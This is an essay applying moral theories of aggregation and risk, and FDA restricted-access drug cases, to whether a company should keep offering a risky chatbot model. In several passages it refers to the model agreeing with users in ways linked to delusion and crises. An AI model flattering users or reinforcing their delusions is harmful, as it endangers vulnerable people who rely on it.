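Horton's (2020) argument in *Aggregation, Risk, and Reductio* is therefore about choices instead of outcomes. Patrick Wu sets out a version of it in *Aggregation and Reductio*. Curing someone's headache seems fine even if it carries a tiny risk of killing someone else, since people take that kind of risk when they drive to the pharmacy for aspirin. Wu then imagines a corridor with an enormous number of buttons. Each button cures one headache and gives a stranger one ticket in a lottery with as many tickets as buttons. After the last button, whoever holds the winning ticket dies. Each press seems permissible,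 but pressing every button is certain to kill someone for the sake of curing headaches.

Patrick Wu replies that a series of permissible choices can add up to something impermissible, as also happens in other parts of morality. It is permissible to refuse to give up a tiny fraction of a cent so that a stranger gains a dollar. But if you refused often enough, you would save one dollar in total while a vast number of strangers each missed out on a dollar, which seems wrong. This reply is plausible, and it matters for chatbots. The risk in any one conversation may be negligible, but a company that decides whether to offer a model for another year is deciding about all the conversations together, so it can't justify its decision by pointing out how safe each one is.

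*Always Aggregate* (Horton, 2018) raised another problem, and *Limited Aggregation's Non-Fatal Non-Dilemma* (Hart, 2024) illustrates it with hospital wards. Hart assumes that four lost limbs balance one death, and that lost fingers are relevant to paralysis but not to death.

| Choice | One side | Other side | Whom to save |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made separately | 1 death | 5 lost limbs | The 5 limbs |
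| Made separately | 100 cases of paralysis | 1,000 lost fingers | The 1,000 fingers |
| Combined | 1 death and 100 cases of paralysis | 5 lost limbs and 1,000 lost fingers | The life and the 100 people facing paralysis |

Both losing groups win once the hospital merges the wards. Hart thinks we should first match each claim with the closest relevant claim on the other side. In the combined choice, the limbs are matched with cases of paralysis. That leaves no relevant claim to match the death, so the fingers no longer count. He compares this to football, where a team can win even though each of its players is worse than the opposing player in the same position.

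This puzzle could arise in practice, since OpenAI has retired several models on the same day. A company might find that it should keep an old model when it considers that model alone, but withdraw it as part of a package. Hart would combine choices only when one limits the other. On this view, the company should judge two models separately if it could retire one and keep the other, but together if the same few engineers could maintain only one of them.

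A further objection is that an option we would never choose can affect what we should do. Suppose that a lost finger is relevant when weighed against paralysis but not against death. Saving a billion fingers might then outweigh preventing a thousand cases of paralysis. But if we had a third option, saving one person from death, the fingers would no longer count and we should prevent the paralysis, even though that person would still die. Voorhoeve compares this to offering a spare room. You may refuse to take in an asylum seeker because you want to live alone. But if a friend to whom you owe a favour also asks to stay, living alone is no longer acceptable, and you may take in the asylum seeker instead of the friend. Privitera (2017), in *Aggregate Relevant Claims in Rescue Cases?*, argues that Voorhoeve still hasn't solved the problems that such circular choices create.

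The relevant-claims view therefore has problems, though Mann (2026) still defends it. People who add up all losses, however small, avoid these problems, but they have to accept that sparing enough people a slightly shorter menu of models could justify a death.

### A small risk to everyone or a death to someone

A company usually doesn't know in advance which of its users will die because of a model. When it weighs the objection to keeping the model, it could count either a small risk to each user or the death of someone it can't yet identify.

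Frick (2015), in *Contractualism and social risk*, defends the first of these approaches, known as *ex ante*, with an example that Rüger (2018) examines in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*. A virus will kill a million children unless they are vaccinated. One vaccine would save them all but leave each child with one paralysed leg. Another would give each child a 99.9% chance of full health and a 0.1% chance of death, so about 1,000 would die. If full health is worth 10, life with a paralysed leg 8 and death 0, the riskier vaccine is worth 9.99 to each child and the safer one only 8. Frick would choose the riskier vaccine because it gives every child better prospects.

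On an *ex post* approach, we look at how things will turn out. Some children will almost certainly die from the riskier vaccine, and their complaint is stronger than any complaint about a leg, so we should choose the safer vaccine. Scanlon originally took this approach, but in *Reply to Zofia Stemplowska* (2013) he accepted that we should sometimes judge risk *ex ante*.

Whether users' grief at losing a model outweighs the deaths it may cause can depend on whether the company judges ex ante or ex post. Suppose, with an invented figure, that GPT-4o raises each of 300,000 users' chance of dying by 1 in 100,000 a year. At $10 million per death, the risk costs each user $100 a year, while the model is worth $288 to them. Keeping it is therefore good for every user ex ante, when judged by each person's prospects. An ex post approach looks instead at the likely outcomes, and the company should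 expect about three deaths a year and can be 95% sure of at least one. On that approach, it should withdraw the model.

It seems strange for a user's complaint to depend on how many other people face the same risk. If a service had only 3,000 users, the chance of any death would be 3% a year. Curran notes that ex post theories have to discount a death that probably won't happen, or they would forbid planes from flying over inhabited islands. The smaller service might therefore be allowed to keep the model, even though each of its users faces the same danger. Francis makes a similar objection.

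Rüger's objection to the ex ante approach is just as serious. Suppose a villain has put 26 hostages in glass boxes. He will either kill the one in the weakest box or permanently disfigure the other 25, and you must choose which. If you can see that Zeta is in the weakest box, both approaches tell you to save her. If the boxes are opaque, each hostage has a 1-in-26 chance of being in the weakest one. If disfigurement reduces well-being from 10 to 9.5, each hostage's expected well-being is 9.62 if you let the villain kill and 9.52 if you save the person in the weakest box, so the ex ante approach tells you to let that person die. Rüger sees no reason why the choice should depend on whether the glass is transparent.

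This means a company's ignorance could make a dangerous model easier to justify. Frick allows us to skip a test that would identify the victims if the test is too expensive. But OpenAI already looks for signs of distress in conversations. If it found that 300 of the 300,000 users bore all the risk, each of them would have a 1% chance of dying in a year, which is a loss of $100,000 on the same scale. They would have a powerful complaint even ex ante, while everyone else would have none. Keeping the model for most users and protecting those 300 would satisfy both approaches, provided the company could reliably identify them.

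### Victims with names

The ex ante approach also gives priority to people we can identify. In another of Frick's examples, a miner called Jones is trapped, and the money needed to rescue him could instead reduce 100 other miners' risk of a fatal accident from 3% to 1%. That would save two lives on average, but Frick would rescue Jones, because nobody else has so much at stake. With 1,000 other miners, the money would save 20 lives on average, and Frick accepts that at some number like this we should let Jones die. He explains this by adding a separate concern for people's overall well-being, an addition Rüger finds ad hoc.

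If GPT-4o really keeps Estrella alive, he is in Jones's position. Gordon has already died, so withdrawing the model cannot help him. The lawsuits identify past victims, but the people a withdrawal would save are future users whom nobody can identify yet. A company could easily give them too little weight compared with the users who write to it every day.

Francis thinks that saving 800 people whom a lottery will select from eight million is clearly more important than saving one person we can name. He proposes that even a small risk of death should always count when weighed against someone's certain death, so that enough small risks can outweigh it. But he thinks a small risk of death to each person shouldn't stop lesser benefits from counting. He roughly estimates that pollution from making in-flight entertainment systems could cause 100 to 330 deaths a year, yet it is far from obvious that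 airlines should give up the systems.

This position seems the most workable for a chatbot. A company could keep a model if each user's benefit exceeded their own risk and the total benefit justified the harm to others. If some people's lives depended on keeping the model and other people's on withdrawing it, the company would choose the option that saved more lives, whether or not anyone knew whose they were. The drawback, to which Rüger objects, is that enough minor benefits could outweigh a death as long as nobody knows whose it will be.

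### What consent changes

Francis mentions the suggestion that people who accept a risk in exchange for a benefit withdraw their complaint against it. Scanlon's account of responsibility is more demanding. It requires, roughly, that people had a good enough opportunity to avoid the harm by choosing differently. An adult who knows the risk, has a decent alternative and still picks GPT-4o has a weaker complaint if things go badly, even ex post. This is a good argument for letting informed adults keep a somewhat risky model.

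Few of GPT-4o's users had the opportunity to give informed consent to the risk, because most got the model by default and nobody told them how likely it was to harm them. Users also cannot consent on behalf of anyone a deluded user might attack.

Consent is weakest when the harm affects a person's judgement, as a delusion does, which is why Altman thought a signed waiver would not be enough. But distress alone doesn't make people unable to consent. A grieving or even suicidal user may understand that the model tends to agree with them. Doctors normally ask whether a patient can understand and weigh the particular decision, and a company could apply the same standard.

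Agreeing in advance doesn't fully solve this either. A user who accepts a small risk of delusion has not agreed that the company may carry on as before once the delusion is visible, just as a patient who accepts the risk of bleeding during surgery has not agreed that the surgeon may ignore the bleeding. The company could instead ask users, while they are well, to agree that it may switch them to another model or contact a friend they have named if they show signs of losing touch with reality. It could also make this agreement a condition of keeping the model, since someone who refuses is asking for access even after they can no longer judge the danger.

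## Restricted access instead of withdrawal in medicine

Doctors often give patients a risky drug only if they accept certain safeguards. In a *restricted access programme*, a company goes on supplying a drug only to patients who meet set conditions, and someone monitors what happens to them. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) uses such programmes for drugs that help some patients a great deal but occasionally injure or kill others. It can also choose milder or stricter measures:

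| Measure | How it limits the danger | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Warnings | Patients and doctors learn which symptoms mean they should stop | Alosetron, summer 2000 |
| Narrower approved use | Only patients with the most to gain get the drug | Alosetron, from 2002 |
| Enrolment | Doctors, patients or both must register first | Natalizumab, from 2006 |
| Research supply | The drug leaves the market, but a small group can get it as an experimental treatment | Cisapride, after its withdrawal |

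About 1,000 patients obtained cisapride, a stomach drug that could cause dangerous heart rhythms, after it left the market, and about 3,000 had got phenformin, a diabetes drug, in the same way. These figures come from *Testimony Concerning Alosetron (Lotronex)*, which Sidney Wolfe and Paul Stolley gave to an FDA committee in April 2002. Wolfe ran the health research group at Public Citizen, and Stolley had been an epidemiology consultant at the FDA.

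Measures milder than withdrawal often fail. In *Testimony Concerning Alosetron (Lotronex)*, Wolfe (2004) listed four drugs, including cisapride, that had left the market after the FDA tried to manage their risks. He supported risk-management programmes for effective, life-saving drugs, but he didn't think alosetron was one.

### Alosetron's approval and withdrawal

On 9 February 2000, after a seven-month priority review, the FDA approved alosetron, sold as Lotronex, for women with irritable bowel syndrome whose main symptom was diarrhoea. The disease isn't life-threatening, but severe cases can keep people from working or leaving home. According to the FDA's *Questions and Answers Lotronex (LOW-trah-nex) Tablets*, approval rested on two 12-week trials with 1,273 women, in which the drug relieved pain and urgency better than a placebo. Doctors had seen four cases of ischaemic colitis in the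 studies, and all cleared up when the patient stopped taking the drug.

Worse cases appeared within months. The FDA called a public meeting in June and kept the drug on sale with a new leaflet for patients. In *Lotronex and the FDA* (2001), Richard Horton, the editor of the medical journal The Lancet, reported that some of the agency's own scientists thought the leaflet could not work. It told women to stop taking the drug if their abdominal discomfort increased, but abdominal pain is a main symptom of the disease. Senior officials dismissed the objection.

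By 10 November the FDA had reviewed 70 serious cases, 49 of colitis and 21 of severe constipation. Ten patients had needed surgery and three had died. Later death counts are higher, partly because more reports came in. Wolfe and Stolley cite 13 deaths by the end of 2001, seven of which the FDA thought were strongly associated with the drug.

In *Letter Regarding Lotronex from Dr. Janet Woodcock*, Woodcock (2000) told patients who had written to the FDA that the agency had offered the manufacturer, Glaxo Wellcome, a restricted programme that would have kept the drug available to severely affected patients. The company chose instead to withdraw it on 28 November. The sociologists Courtney Davis and John Abraham found that the company did not consider such limited sales commercially viable, according to a blog post summarising their research, *The "Emergent Patient-Industry Complex" and Regulatory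 Capture* (2011).

### The patients' campaign

Patients sent the FDA a flood of emails asking for alosetron back. The Lotronex Action Group, which grew out of an online support community, led the campaign with a foundation for bowel disorders that Glaxo openly funded. According to Abraham and Davis, in *Risk Management, New Drug Assessment and the adequacy of Health Protection*, the Action Group and the FDA also asked Glaxo to supply the drug on compassionate grounds, but the company refused for commercial reasons. Patients could therefore get alosetron only if it returned to the market.

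At the FDA's hearing in April 2002, Diana Hoyt of Atlanta said she had taken four anti-diarrhoea pills and put on a nappy so she could speak for a few minutes. The Los Angeles Times' *FDA Panel, Amid Patients’ Pleas, Urges Clearing Lotronex for Sale* reports that two lawyers for injured patients argued against the return of alosetron (Lotronex). Nobody who had nearly died of colitis testified, according to the blog post. The panel recommended bringing the drug back only for the sickest patients, through specially trained doctors and with a national database to track everyone who took it.

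On 7 June the FDA (2002) announced the drug's return for women with severe disease who had not responded to conventional treatment. Less than 5% of cases of irritable bowel syndrome are severe, and only some of those mainly involve diarrhoea. It was the first time the agency had let a drug return after a withdrawal for safety reasons. California Healthline's *FDA Allows Irritable Bowel Syndrome Drug Lotronex to Return to Market* describes the main conditions:

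- Doctors had to declare that they could diagnose the disease and treat the drug's side effects.
- Patients had to sign an agreement acknowledging the risks, and see their doctor for each refill.
- Pharmacists could fill only prescriptions with a special sticker from an enrolled doctor.
- The recommended dose was half the earlier one.

These rules were looser than the panel's. Doctors vouched for their own competence, and Public Citizen complained that there was no registry of patients.

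### Use and injuries after the return

About 275,000 people had taken alosetron before the withdrawal, and press reports estimated that 100,000 would qualify under the new rules. Far fewer took it; the manufacturer's estimate, cited by Wolfe, was 9,365 patients in a little over a year. Lewis, a doctor on the speakers' bureau of the company that later sold the drug, suggests that safety concerns and fear of legal trouble put doctors off, and that there may also have been fewer suitable patients than expected. The manufacturer, by then GlaxoSmithKline, worried that it was failing patients who needed the drug and proposed removing some of the barriers, a suggestion Wolfe called "nothing but ghoulish".

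He had some evidence that the programme was not making the drug safer. Before the withdrawal, there had been 85 reports of ischaemic colitis among 275,000 patients, or 0.31 per 1,000. Among the 9,365 patients in the programme, there had been eight, or 0.85 per 1,000, almost three times the earlier reported rate.

Part of the increase came from better reporting. The company now surveyed patients directly, and patients, not doctors, made four of the eight colitis reports. Patients may also have taken the drug for longer, which raises the number of cases per patient even if the yearly risk stays the same. Wolfe thought differences in reporting could explain some of the gap but not all.

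Later studies accounted for how long people took the drug by counting cases per *patient-year*, which is one person taking it for one year.

| Source of the figure | Ischaemic colitis per 1,000 patient-years |
|---|---|
| 24-week trial before the withdrawal (10 of 1,819 women) | 16.9 |
| Cases under the programme, November 2002 to June 2008 | 0.95 |
| Cases under the programme, November 2002 to December 2011 | 1.03 |

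The figure up to 2008 comes from *Ischemic colitis and complications of constipation associated with the use of alosetron* (2010), which found that the rate was similar to the pre-withdrawal rate. The longer series comes from *A 9-year evaluation of temporal trends in alosetron postmarketing safety* (Tong, Nicandro and colleagues, 2013), which found that the colitis rate stayed flat while serious complications of constipation became less common.

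The rate in the trial was about 16 times as high as the rates under the programme. Most cases in ordinary use probably went unreported, though the researchers in the trial may also have caught mild cases that a doctor would miss. None of the 899 women on other treatments in the trial developed colitis, so the drug was clearly dangerous. A company that relied on complaints to count the people harmed by a chatbot could be wrong by a similar factor.

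The injuries did seem to become less severe. Up to June 2008, nobody with colitis or constipation complications under the programme needed surgery or died. Before the drug returned, 11 of 84 people with reported colitis had needed surgery, as had 34 of 113 with serious complications of constipation. If each prescription lasted a month, the programme's rates imply about 16 cases of colitis and six of constipation by June 2008. If injuries had been as severe as before, the chance that none of those 22 people needed surgery would have been about 1%. The real improvement may be smaller, because the surveys probably picked up mild cases that would have gone unreported earlier. But it is plausible that patients who knew the warning signs stopped taking the drug sooner.

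Compliance was poor, which makes it harder to attribute any benefit to the paperwork. According to Wolfe, a fifth of the doctors prescribing alosetron had not enrolled, a fifth of the patients did not meet all the criteria for severe disease, and only 36% of patients had completed the first survey.

In 2016 the FDA made the training for doctors voluntary and dropped the stickers. It ended the programme in September 2023, as The Pharma Letter's *FDA eliminates REMS for Lotronex (alosetron hydrochloride)* (2023) reported. The FDA's *Lotronex (alosetron hydrochloride) Information* explains that injuries had not become more frequent or more severe after the 2016 changes, that use was falling, and that patients now had alternatives. The strongest warnings remain on the label. A company could handle a restricted model as the FDA handled Lotronex, by loosening the rules in stages and checking for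 harm before removing them.

### Regulatory capture or a victory for patients

In *Alosetron*, Moynihan (2002) asked whether the case was *regulatory capture*, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees, or a victory for patients' rights.

Richard Horton argued that the drug industry had captured the FDA. Drug companies' fees paid for much of the FDA's drug reviews, and doctors at the agency had said in a 1998 survey that they felt more pressure to approve drugs. He reported that FDA scientists who criticised alosetron felt intimidated, and that senior officials were settling the terms of its return with the company in private. GlaxoSmithKline denied any back channel. Davis and Abraham add that patient groups, some of them funded by industry, helped the company by making the return look like a response to public demand. They call this alliance a "patient-industry complex".

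Supporters of Lotronex's return thought the regulator had finally listened to patients. Patient Focused Medicines Development's *How patients’ voices can change drug approval* (2018) credits patients with showing that they would accept more risk than experts expected, and with explaining how disabling the disease could be. According to BioCentury's *FDA finds a way for Lotronex* (2002), FDA official Victor Raczkowski said the agency had acted because of strong demand from patients, although there had been "a lot of pressure not to do it".

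Each account fits part of the evidence. The FDA's terms were weaker than its panel wanted, which suggests the company had influence. But the FDA had offered restricted access before the patients' campaign began, on terms the company considered ruinous. A regulator that cared only about the company's interests would probably not have proposed those terms. The patients got their drug back, but they had needed a campaign partly because the company would not supply a small market.

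The results do not fully support either side. Wolfe and Stolley predicted that the FDA would have to ban the drug again, and it never did. But the FDA scientists who said no plan could prevent colitis were right, since the rate of colitis hardly changed. The number of people exposed to the risk changed most, falling from 275,000 in nine months to 29,072 in more than five years.

### Natalizumab

The case for bringing back natalizumab, sold as Tysabri, was stronger. In large trials this multiple sclerosis drug reduced relapses by 67% and new brain lesions by 83%, according to *Updates and advances in multiple sclerosis neurotherapeutics*. The FDA approved it in November 2004. Its makers withdrew it early in 2005 after three patients developed a rare brain infection. Two of the three died. The Barcelona patients in Tur and colleagues' survey of attitudes to risk were worried about the same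 infection.

An FDA committee voted unanimously in March 2006 to bring Tysabri back. Patients strongly favoured this even though they knew the infection could kill them, according to slides published by the National Academies. The drug was about twice as effective as others at preventing relapses, according to California Healthline's *FDA Approves Restricted Return of Tysabri*. When the FDA allowed it back in June, it acknowledged that more patients would die (FDAnews, 2006).

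The new programme, called TOUCH, was stricter than alosetron's. Only certified prescribers could use natalizumab, and every patient had to enrol. Patients could not take it with other drugs that affect the immune system, and doctors were generally supposed to use it only after other treatments had failed.

The programme did not stop the infections. *Is the risk of progressive multifocal leukoencephalopathy the real reason* reports more than 664 cases among 152,500 patients worldwide by June 2016. Since the infection kills about a fifth of those who get it, that implies roughly 130 deaths. In the slides *Progressive Multifocal Leukoencephalopathy (PML) in Natalizumab-Treated Patients*, Russell Katz, who worked in the FDA's neurology division, ended a summary of the programme with the question "Does it really help?" As a partial answer, he noted that registration allowed the FDA to follow the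 infection rate as it developed and quickly update its warnings.

Researchers gradually learned who was at risk. The infection comes from a common virus, and a blood test can detect antibodies to it. The risk is higher in people who have these antibodies, have been treated for more than two years, or have taken drugs that suppress the immune system. In January 2012, antibody status was added to the FDA-approved prescribing information as a risk factor, according to *Statistical analysis of PML incidences of natalizumab-treated patients from 2009 to 2016* (Campagnolo, Dong and colleagues, 2016).

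Tur and colleagues sorted their 114 natalizumab patients in this way. The estimates below are the more recent of the two sets they give.

| Antibodies to the virus | More than two years of treatment | Earlier immune-suppressing drugs | Infections per 1,000 patients | Patients in the survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 11.1 | 3 |
| Yes | Yes | No | 4.6 | 32 |
| Yes | No | Yes | 1.6 | 2 |
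| Yes | No | No | 0.56 | 17 |
| No | Either | Either | Under 0.09 | 60 |

The 35 patients in the top two rows accounted for about nine tenths of the group's total risk. If they all switched to another drug, the other 79 could stay on natalizumab with very little danger. Doctors can also keep high-risk patients on the drug and watch them more closely. *Monoclonal Antibodies in the Treatment of Relapsing Multiple Sclerosis* recommends brain scans every three to six months for such patients, and a repeat blood test every six months for patients without antibodies.

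*The TOUCH program and natalizumab* criticises the programme for not requiring doctors to test for antibodies, report the result to the company or tell the patient. The paper calls for mandatory reporting.

### Conditions for restricting a product

At an internal meeting in April 2002, FDA staff listed the features of an ideal drug for restricted approval. The disease would be life-threatening, uncommon and well defined. The drug would clearly work, patients would have no equally good option, and doctors would understand the danger and be able to reduce it. Wolfe and Stolley thought alosetron had none of these features. Its later record suggests that a restricted drug can fall well short of the ideal. But the decision was much easier for natalizumab, which met more of the conditions.

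| Condition | Alosetron | Natalizumab |
|---|---|---|
| Proven benefit | Modest on average | Large |
| No good substitute | Few for severe disease in 2002; more by 2023 | Other drugs about half as effective in 2006 |
| A way to identify who is at risk | None found | Blood test and treatment history |
| Monitoring | Doctors' reports and a patient survey | Compulsory registration of every patient |
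| Gatekeeper | Doctors who vouched for themselves | Certified prescribers |

The evidence for alosetron's benefit improved after it returned to the market. Cremonini, Nicandro and colleagues (2012), in *Randomised clinical trial*, studied 705 women with severe disease, the group the new rules allowed to take it. Over four weeks, women on the highest dose lost about 21 fewer hours of work than before treatment, while women on a placebo lost seven fewer. Some of the researchers worked for Prometheus Laboratories, which then sold the drug. The result fits the earlier decision analysis, which found the largest benefit in severe cases.

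Nobody could predict who would get colitis from alosetron, but patients could often notice bleeding or new pain and stop taking the drug in time. Every case in the study up to 2008 improved after the patient promptly stopped. Detecting an injury early can therefore partly make up for being unable to predict it, as long as the injury is reversible.

### Paid access to GPT-4o as a restriction

When OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying users in August 2025, it cut the number of people exposed to the model from hundreds of millions to perhaps a few hundred thousand. As with alosetron, this was probably the most important effect of the restriction. Paying users had also chosen the model instead of getting it by default. But the arrangement does much less well on the conditions that medicine suggests.

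No trial has shown that GPT-4o helps people more than its replacement does. This matters a great deal for people who rely on the model to manage pain or suicidal thoughts, but less for those who like its prose, which they can judge for themselves. Many patients with irritable bowel syndrome improve on a placebo, and users of a comforting chatbot could likewise credit it with a recovery that would have happened anyway.

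OpenAI also did not ask whether a substitute would do. Women had to try conventional treatments before they could get alosetron, but a ChatGPT subscriber could go straight to GPT-4o. The company could have asked people to use the new model for a few weeks first, then offered the old one to anyone who still wanted it. This would not have hurt users who were satisfied with the new model, but it would have been a bad idea for anyone already distressed by losing the old one.

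The $20 subscription required to keep GPT-4o did not identify which users were at risk. Alosetron's narrower indication limited the drug to patients who had more to gain from it, with no sign that they were also in more danger. Limiting GPT-4o to subscribers may have selected users who had more to gain and were also in more danger.

Asking about psychiatric history would identify only some of the people at risk, since most of the patients in the Vanderbilt hospital records were having a first episode. A broader questionnaire would flag many people who would never come to harm. In the earlier example of 60 extra crises a year among 300,000 users, a questionnaire that flagged 80% of the people heading for a crisis and 10% of everyone else would flag about 30,000 users, of whom 48 were heading for a crisis.

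Refusing the model to all 30,000 could still be reasonable. If each of them lost $288 a year, as in the invented survey, preventing one crisis would cost about $180,000. That is worth paying if a crisis counts as a loss of $250,000, but not if it counts as $100,000. Natalizumab's risk factors also flag many people who would stay well. At the rates in the table, about 194 high-risk patients would have to switch drugs to prevent one infection, while in the chatbot example about 625 users would have to be refused to prevent one crisis. Doctors monitor high-risk patients on natalizumab more closely, and doing the same for flagged users would usually be better than refusing them.

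OpenAI could monitor people better than any drug company could, because it could examine every conversation. Its rerouting of sensitive messages was a stronger safeguard than a sticker on a prescription. But it has published nothing about how legacy users fared over the following months. It would also have been unable to track anyone who went into hospital or cancelled a subscription. Alosetron's programme had serious gaps, but it produced injury rates that outsiders could debate.

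The FDA scientists' objection to the alosetron leaflet applies here too. Long, emotional conversations may be a warning sign, but they are also why many users wanted GPT-4o. It is also harder for people to notice their own delusions than a bleeding bowel. A safeguard that relied on users to stop when something felt wrong would fail many of those who needed it most, so a friend, a clinician or the company would have to step in.

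Anyone who paid could use GPT-4o. Requiring a doctor's approval would make no sense for a novelist who wants help with dialogue, and it could make access too difficult for people who would do well with the model. Wolfe and Stolley suggested a simpler rule for alosetron, limiting it to people who had already taken it. OpenAI could likewise have limited GPT-4o to people who used it regularly before August 2025. No new users would have become attached, and the group would have shrunk on its own. The rule would not have protected people who were already attached and at risk, as Austin Gordon's family says he was, so OpenAI would still have needed to monitor them.

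### What screening and monitoring cost in privacy

A screening questionnaire would require 300,000 people to tell a technology company about their mental health so that it could find the few at risk. The answers would create a list of people with psychiatric histories and strong feelings about a chatbot, which hackers could steal and lawyers could demand in court. Patients on alosetron also gave up some privacy, but mostly to a doctor who already knew about their illness.

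Monitoring would be more intrusive. Suppose staff checked each of the roughly 210 users a week with possible signs of psychosis or mania, and three in seven were false alarms, as in the earlier examples. Staff would read the private conversations of about 90 people a week who had shown no real signs of either. The company would also need to keep records for months to see whether users were getting worse, and use health records or follow-up surveys to learn what happened to them.

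People who expect to lose the model if they seem unwell have a reason to hide their symptoms. Wolfe noticed a similar problem with alosetron, where none of the eight reports of serious constipation complications came from the prescribing doctor. Either patients had not told their doctors or the doctors had broken their agreement to report. Chatbot users could avoid certain words, lie on a questionnaire or move to the API. Closer monitoring could therefore make the company's figures look better while the people at most risk became harder to identify.

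The company could reduce these drawbacks by collecting less data. Software could switch models during a worrying conversation without showing the conversation to staff, and the company could keep only a count of these switches and delete it after a few months. An outside research group could follow up a sample of volunteers and publish the rate of serious harm without giving OpenAI anyone's medical records. Users should know about all of this before they choose GPT-4o. Those who declined the extra monitoring would lose GPT-4o but could still use the newer model in ChatGPT.

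## Patient testimony when the evidence is weak or negative

One argument for keeping GPT-4o is that some users say it saved their lives. Drug regulators often hear the same claim about medicines that did poorly in trials. They have to decide how much such testimony proves, knowing that the witnesses may lose a drug they believe is keeping them alive.

### Avastin

In February 2008 the FDA approved the drug Avastin (bevacizumab) for breast cancer that had spread to other parts of the body, although its advisers had voted 5 to 4 against. This was an *accelerated approval*, which lets a company sell a drug for a serious disease based on a substitute measure while it runs further trials (Karst, 2011, *FDA Withdraws Avastin Breast Cancer Indication Approval*). The substitute measure for Avastin was the time before the cancer grew. In the first trial, E2100, adding Avastin to chemotherapy extended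 that time by 5.5 months, but the women did not live significantly longer.

The follow-up trials were disappointing. Pazdur (2010), in *Regulatory Decision to Withdraw Avastin (bevacizumab) First-line Metastatic Breast Cancer Indication*, an internal FDA memo, gives the results:

| Trial | Chemotherapy taken with Avastin | Extra time before the cancer grew (median) |
|---|---|---|
| E2100 | Paclitaxel | 5.5 months |
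| AVADO | Docetaxel | 0.9 months |
| RIBBON1, first group | A taxane or an anthracycline | 1.2 months |
| RIBBON1, second group | Capecitabine | 2.9 months |

Neither these trials nor a fourth, in women who had already had other treatment, found a significant gain in survival. The drug also killed about 1% of participants. Pazdur, who ran the FDA's cancer drug office, suspected that E2100 had overstated the drug's benefit by chance, because the researchers had stopped that trial early.

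Genentech, the manufacturer, appealed, and the FDA held a two-day hearing in June 2011. According to Managed Healthcare Executive (2011), about 30 women with breast cancer pleaded for the drug, often in tears. They said it had given them years of life and the chance to see graduations and weddings. Medical Xpress (2011) reported that one patient's husband called the hearing a "death trial" of the women who relied on Avastin. The panel still voted unanimously against the drug, and FDA commissioner Margaret Hamburg revoked the approval on 18 November.

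Avastin stayed on the market for other cancers, so doctors could still prescribe it for breast cancer. Fox Business' *One Patient's Plea for FDA Approval of Avastin* warned that insurers would probably stop paying for it.

Some patients and doctors suggested that the women who testified were "super-responders", people whom the drug helped far more than average. Pazdur had already accepted that some patients might benefit, but the trials did not show that such a group existed or how doctors could identify its members in advance. The women's accounts couldn't show this either, because the women had taken Avastin on top of chemotherapy, and it was very hard to tell which drug had helped.

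### Why grateful patients appear either way

Some of these women would probably have lived for years without Avastin. Pazdur put the median survival with this disease at 18 to 24 months. If the risk of death stays constant, between 16% and 25% of patients survive at least four years. About 17,000 women were using Avastin for breast cancer, according to Fox Business. Even if the drug did nothing, roughly 2,700 to 4,250 of them could expect to live at least four years, far more than the 30 a campaign would need to find.

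In *NCHR Testimony at FDA on Avastin*, Diana Zuckerman, the president of a research centre on women's health, spoke for the women who had died. She said that for every woman with a wonderful experience, at least one and perhaps two had died or suffered a stroke or another serious reaction. She was right that these women were missing from the hearing, but her ratio has the same weakness as the testimony she was answering, because nobody knew how many of the good experiences or the deaths were due to Avastin. Zuckerman also said that women on Avastin tended to die sooner. In the E2100 trial they lived slightly longer, although the difference could easily have been due to chance.

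A regulator can learn little from the number of witnesses. Suppose 10,000 people take a product, 20% of them would recover without it, and one in 50 of those who recover is willing to testify. Even if the product has no effect, 40 people will be willing to testify.

| What the product does | People who recover | People who testify that it worked |
|---|---|---|
| Helps | 2,500 | 50 |
| Nothing | 2,000 | 40 |
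| Harms | 1,500 | 30 |

A panel would hear from dozens of convincing witnesses in all three cases. It could tell the cases apart only if it knew how willing people were to testify, which it never knows. The witnesses may describe everything that happened to them accurately, but they cannot know what would have happened without the product.

Patient testimony is much stronger evidence when patients almost never recover without the treatment. Type 1 diabetes killed nearly every child who developed it until 1922, when doctors began injecting insulin, so a few recoveries were enough to show that insulin worked. Advanced breast cancer varies too much from one woman to the next for a few long survivors to show that a treatment worked.

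### Relyvrio

ALS gradually paralyses people and usually kills them within a few years. In September 2022, after a campaign by patients, the FDA approved Relyvrio to treat it, based on one trial with 137 participants. According to Alzforum's *Nearly Two Years After FDA Approval, Relyvrio Bombs Phase 3 for ALS*, the manufacturer, Amylyx, persuaded the agency's reluctant advisers by promising, "sort of", to withdraw the drug if a larger trial failed.

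That trial, PHOENIX, followed 664 people for about a year, and in March 2024 Amylyx announced that the drug had not slowed the disease. The p-value was 0.667, so a drug with no effect would produce a difference at least this large about two times in three. Measures of quality of life and muscle function also showed no benefit. Amylyx withdrew Relyvrio on 4 April. *Amylyx Pulls ALS Treatment Off Market* (Managed Healthcare Executive, 2024) reports that a few thousand people were still taking it in late 2023. The Hospitalist (2024) reported that those who wanted to continue could get it free.

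After the PHOENIX trial failed, the ALS Association pointed out that patients had told the FDA they were willing to take the risk that Relyvrio might not work. The result did not prove them wrong about that, because how much to give up for a small chance of slowing a fatal disease is a question about values, and patients are the best judges of it. But ALS progresses at such different speeds that patients could hardly tell from their own experience whether Relyvrio had slowed their decline.

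The approval may therefore have been a reasonable gamble that failed. But insurers paid most of Relyvrio's list price of about $158,000 a year, so patients did not bear the whole cost. Amylyx's promise at least limited how long a mistake could last. An AI company that keeps a model because users say it helps them could make a similar promise by naming in advance the study that will test the claim and the result that would lead it to retire the model.

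### Elevidys

Duchenne muscular dystrophy is an inherited disease that destroys the muscles and eventually the heart, mostly in boys. Elevidys is a one-time gene therapy for it. The FDA approved Elevidys in 2023 and extended the approval to more patients in 2024, although it had missed the main goal of its randomised trial. Over a year, boys on Elevidys gained about 2.6 points on a 34-point scale of movement and boys on a placebo gained 1.9, a difference that could easily have been due to chance.

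The placebo group's improvement matters when judging what families say. Young boys with Duchenne often keep gaining skills for a while before they decline, so parents whose son received a placebo could have watched him improve all year and honestly credited the treatment.

NeurologyLive (2026) reports a bigger advantage, 2.34 points, from a two-year analysis that compared treated boys with an *external control group*, patients from outside the trial who had not received the treatment. This is weaker evidence than the placebo comparison because boys whose families get them into a gene therapy trial may differ from other patients in ways that researchers cannot fully adjust for.

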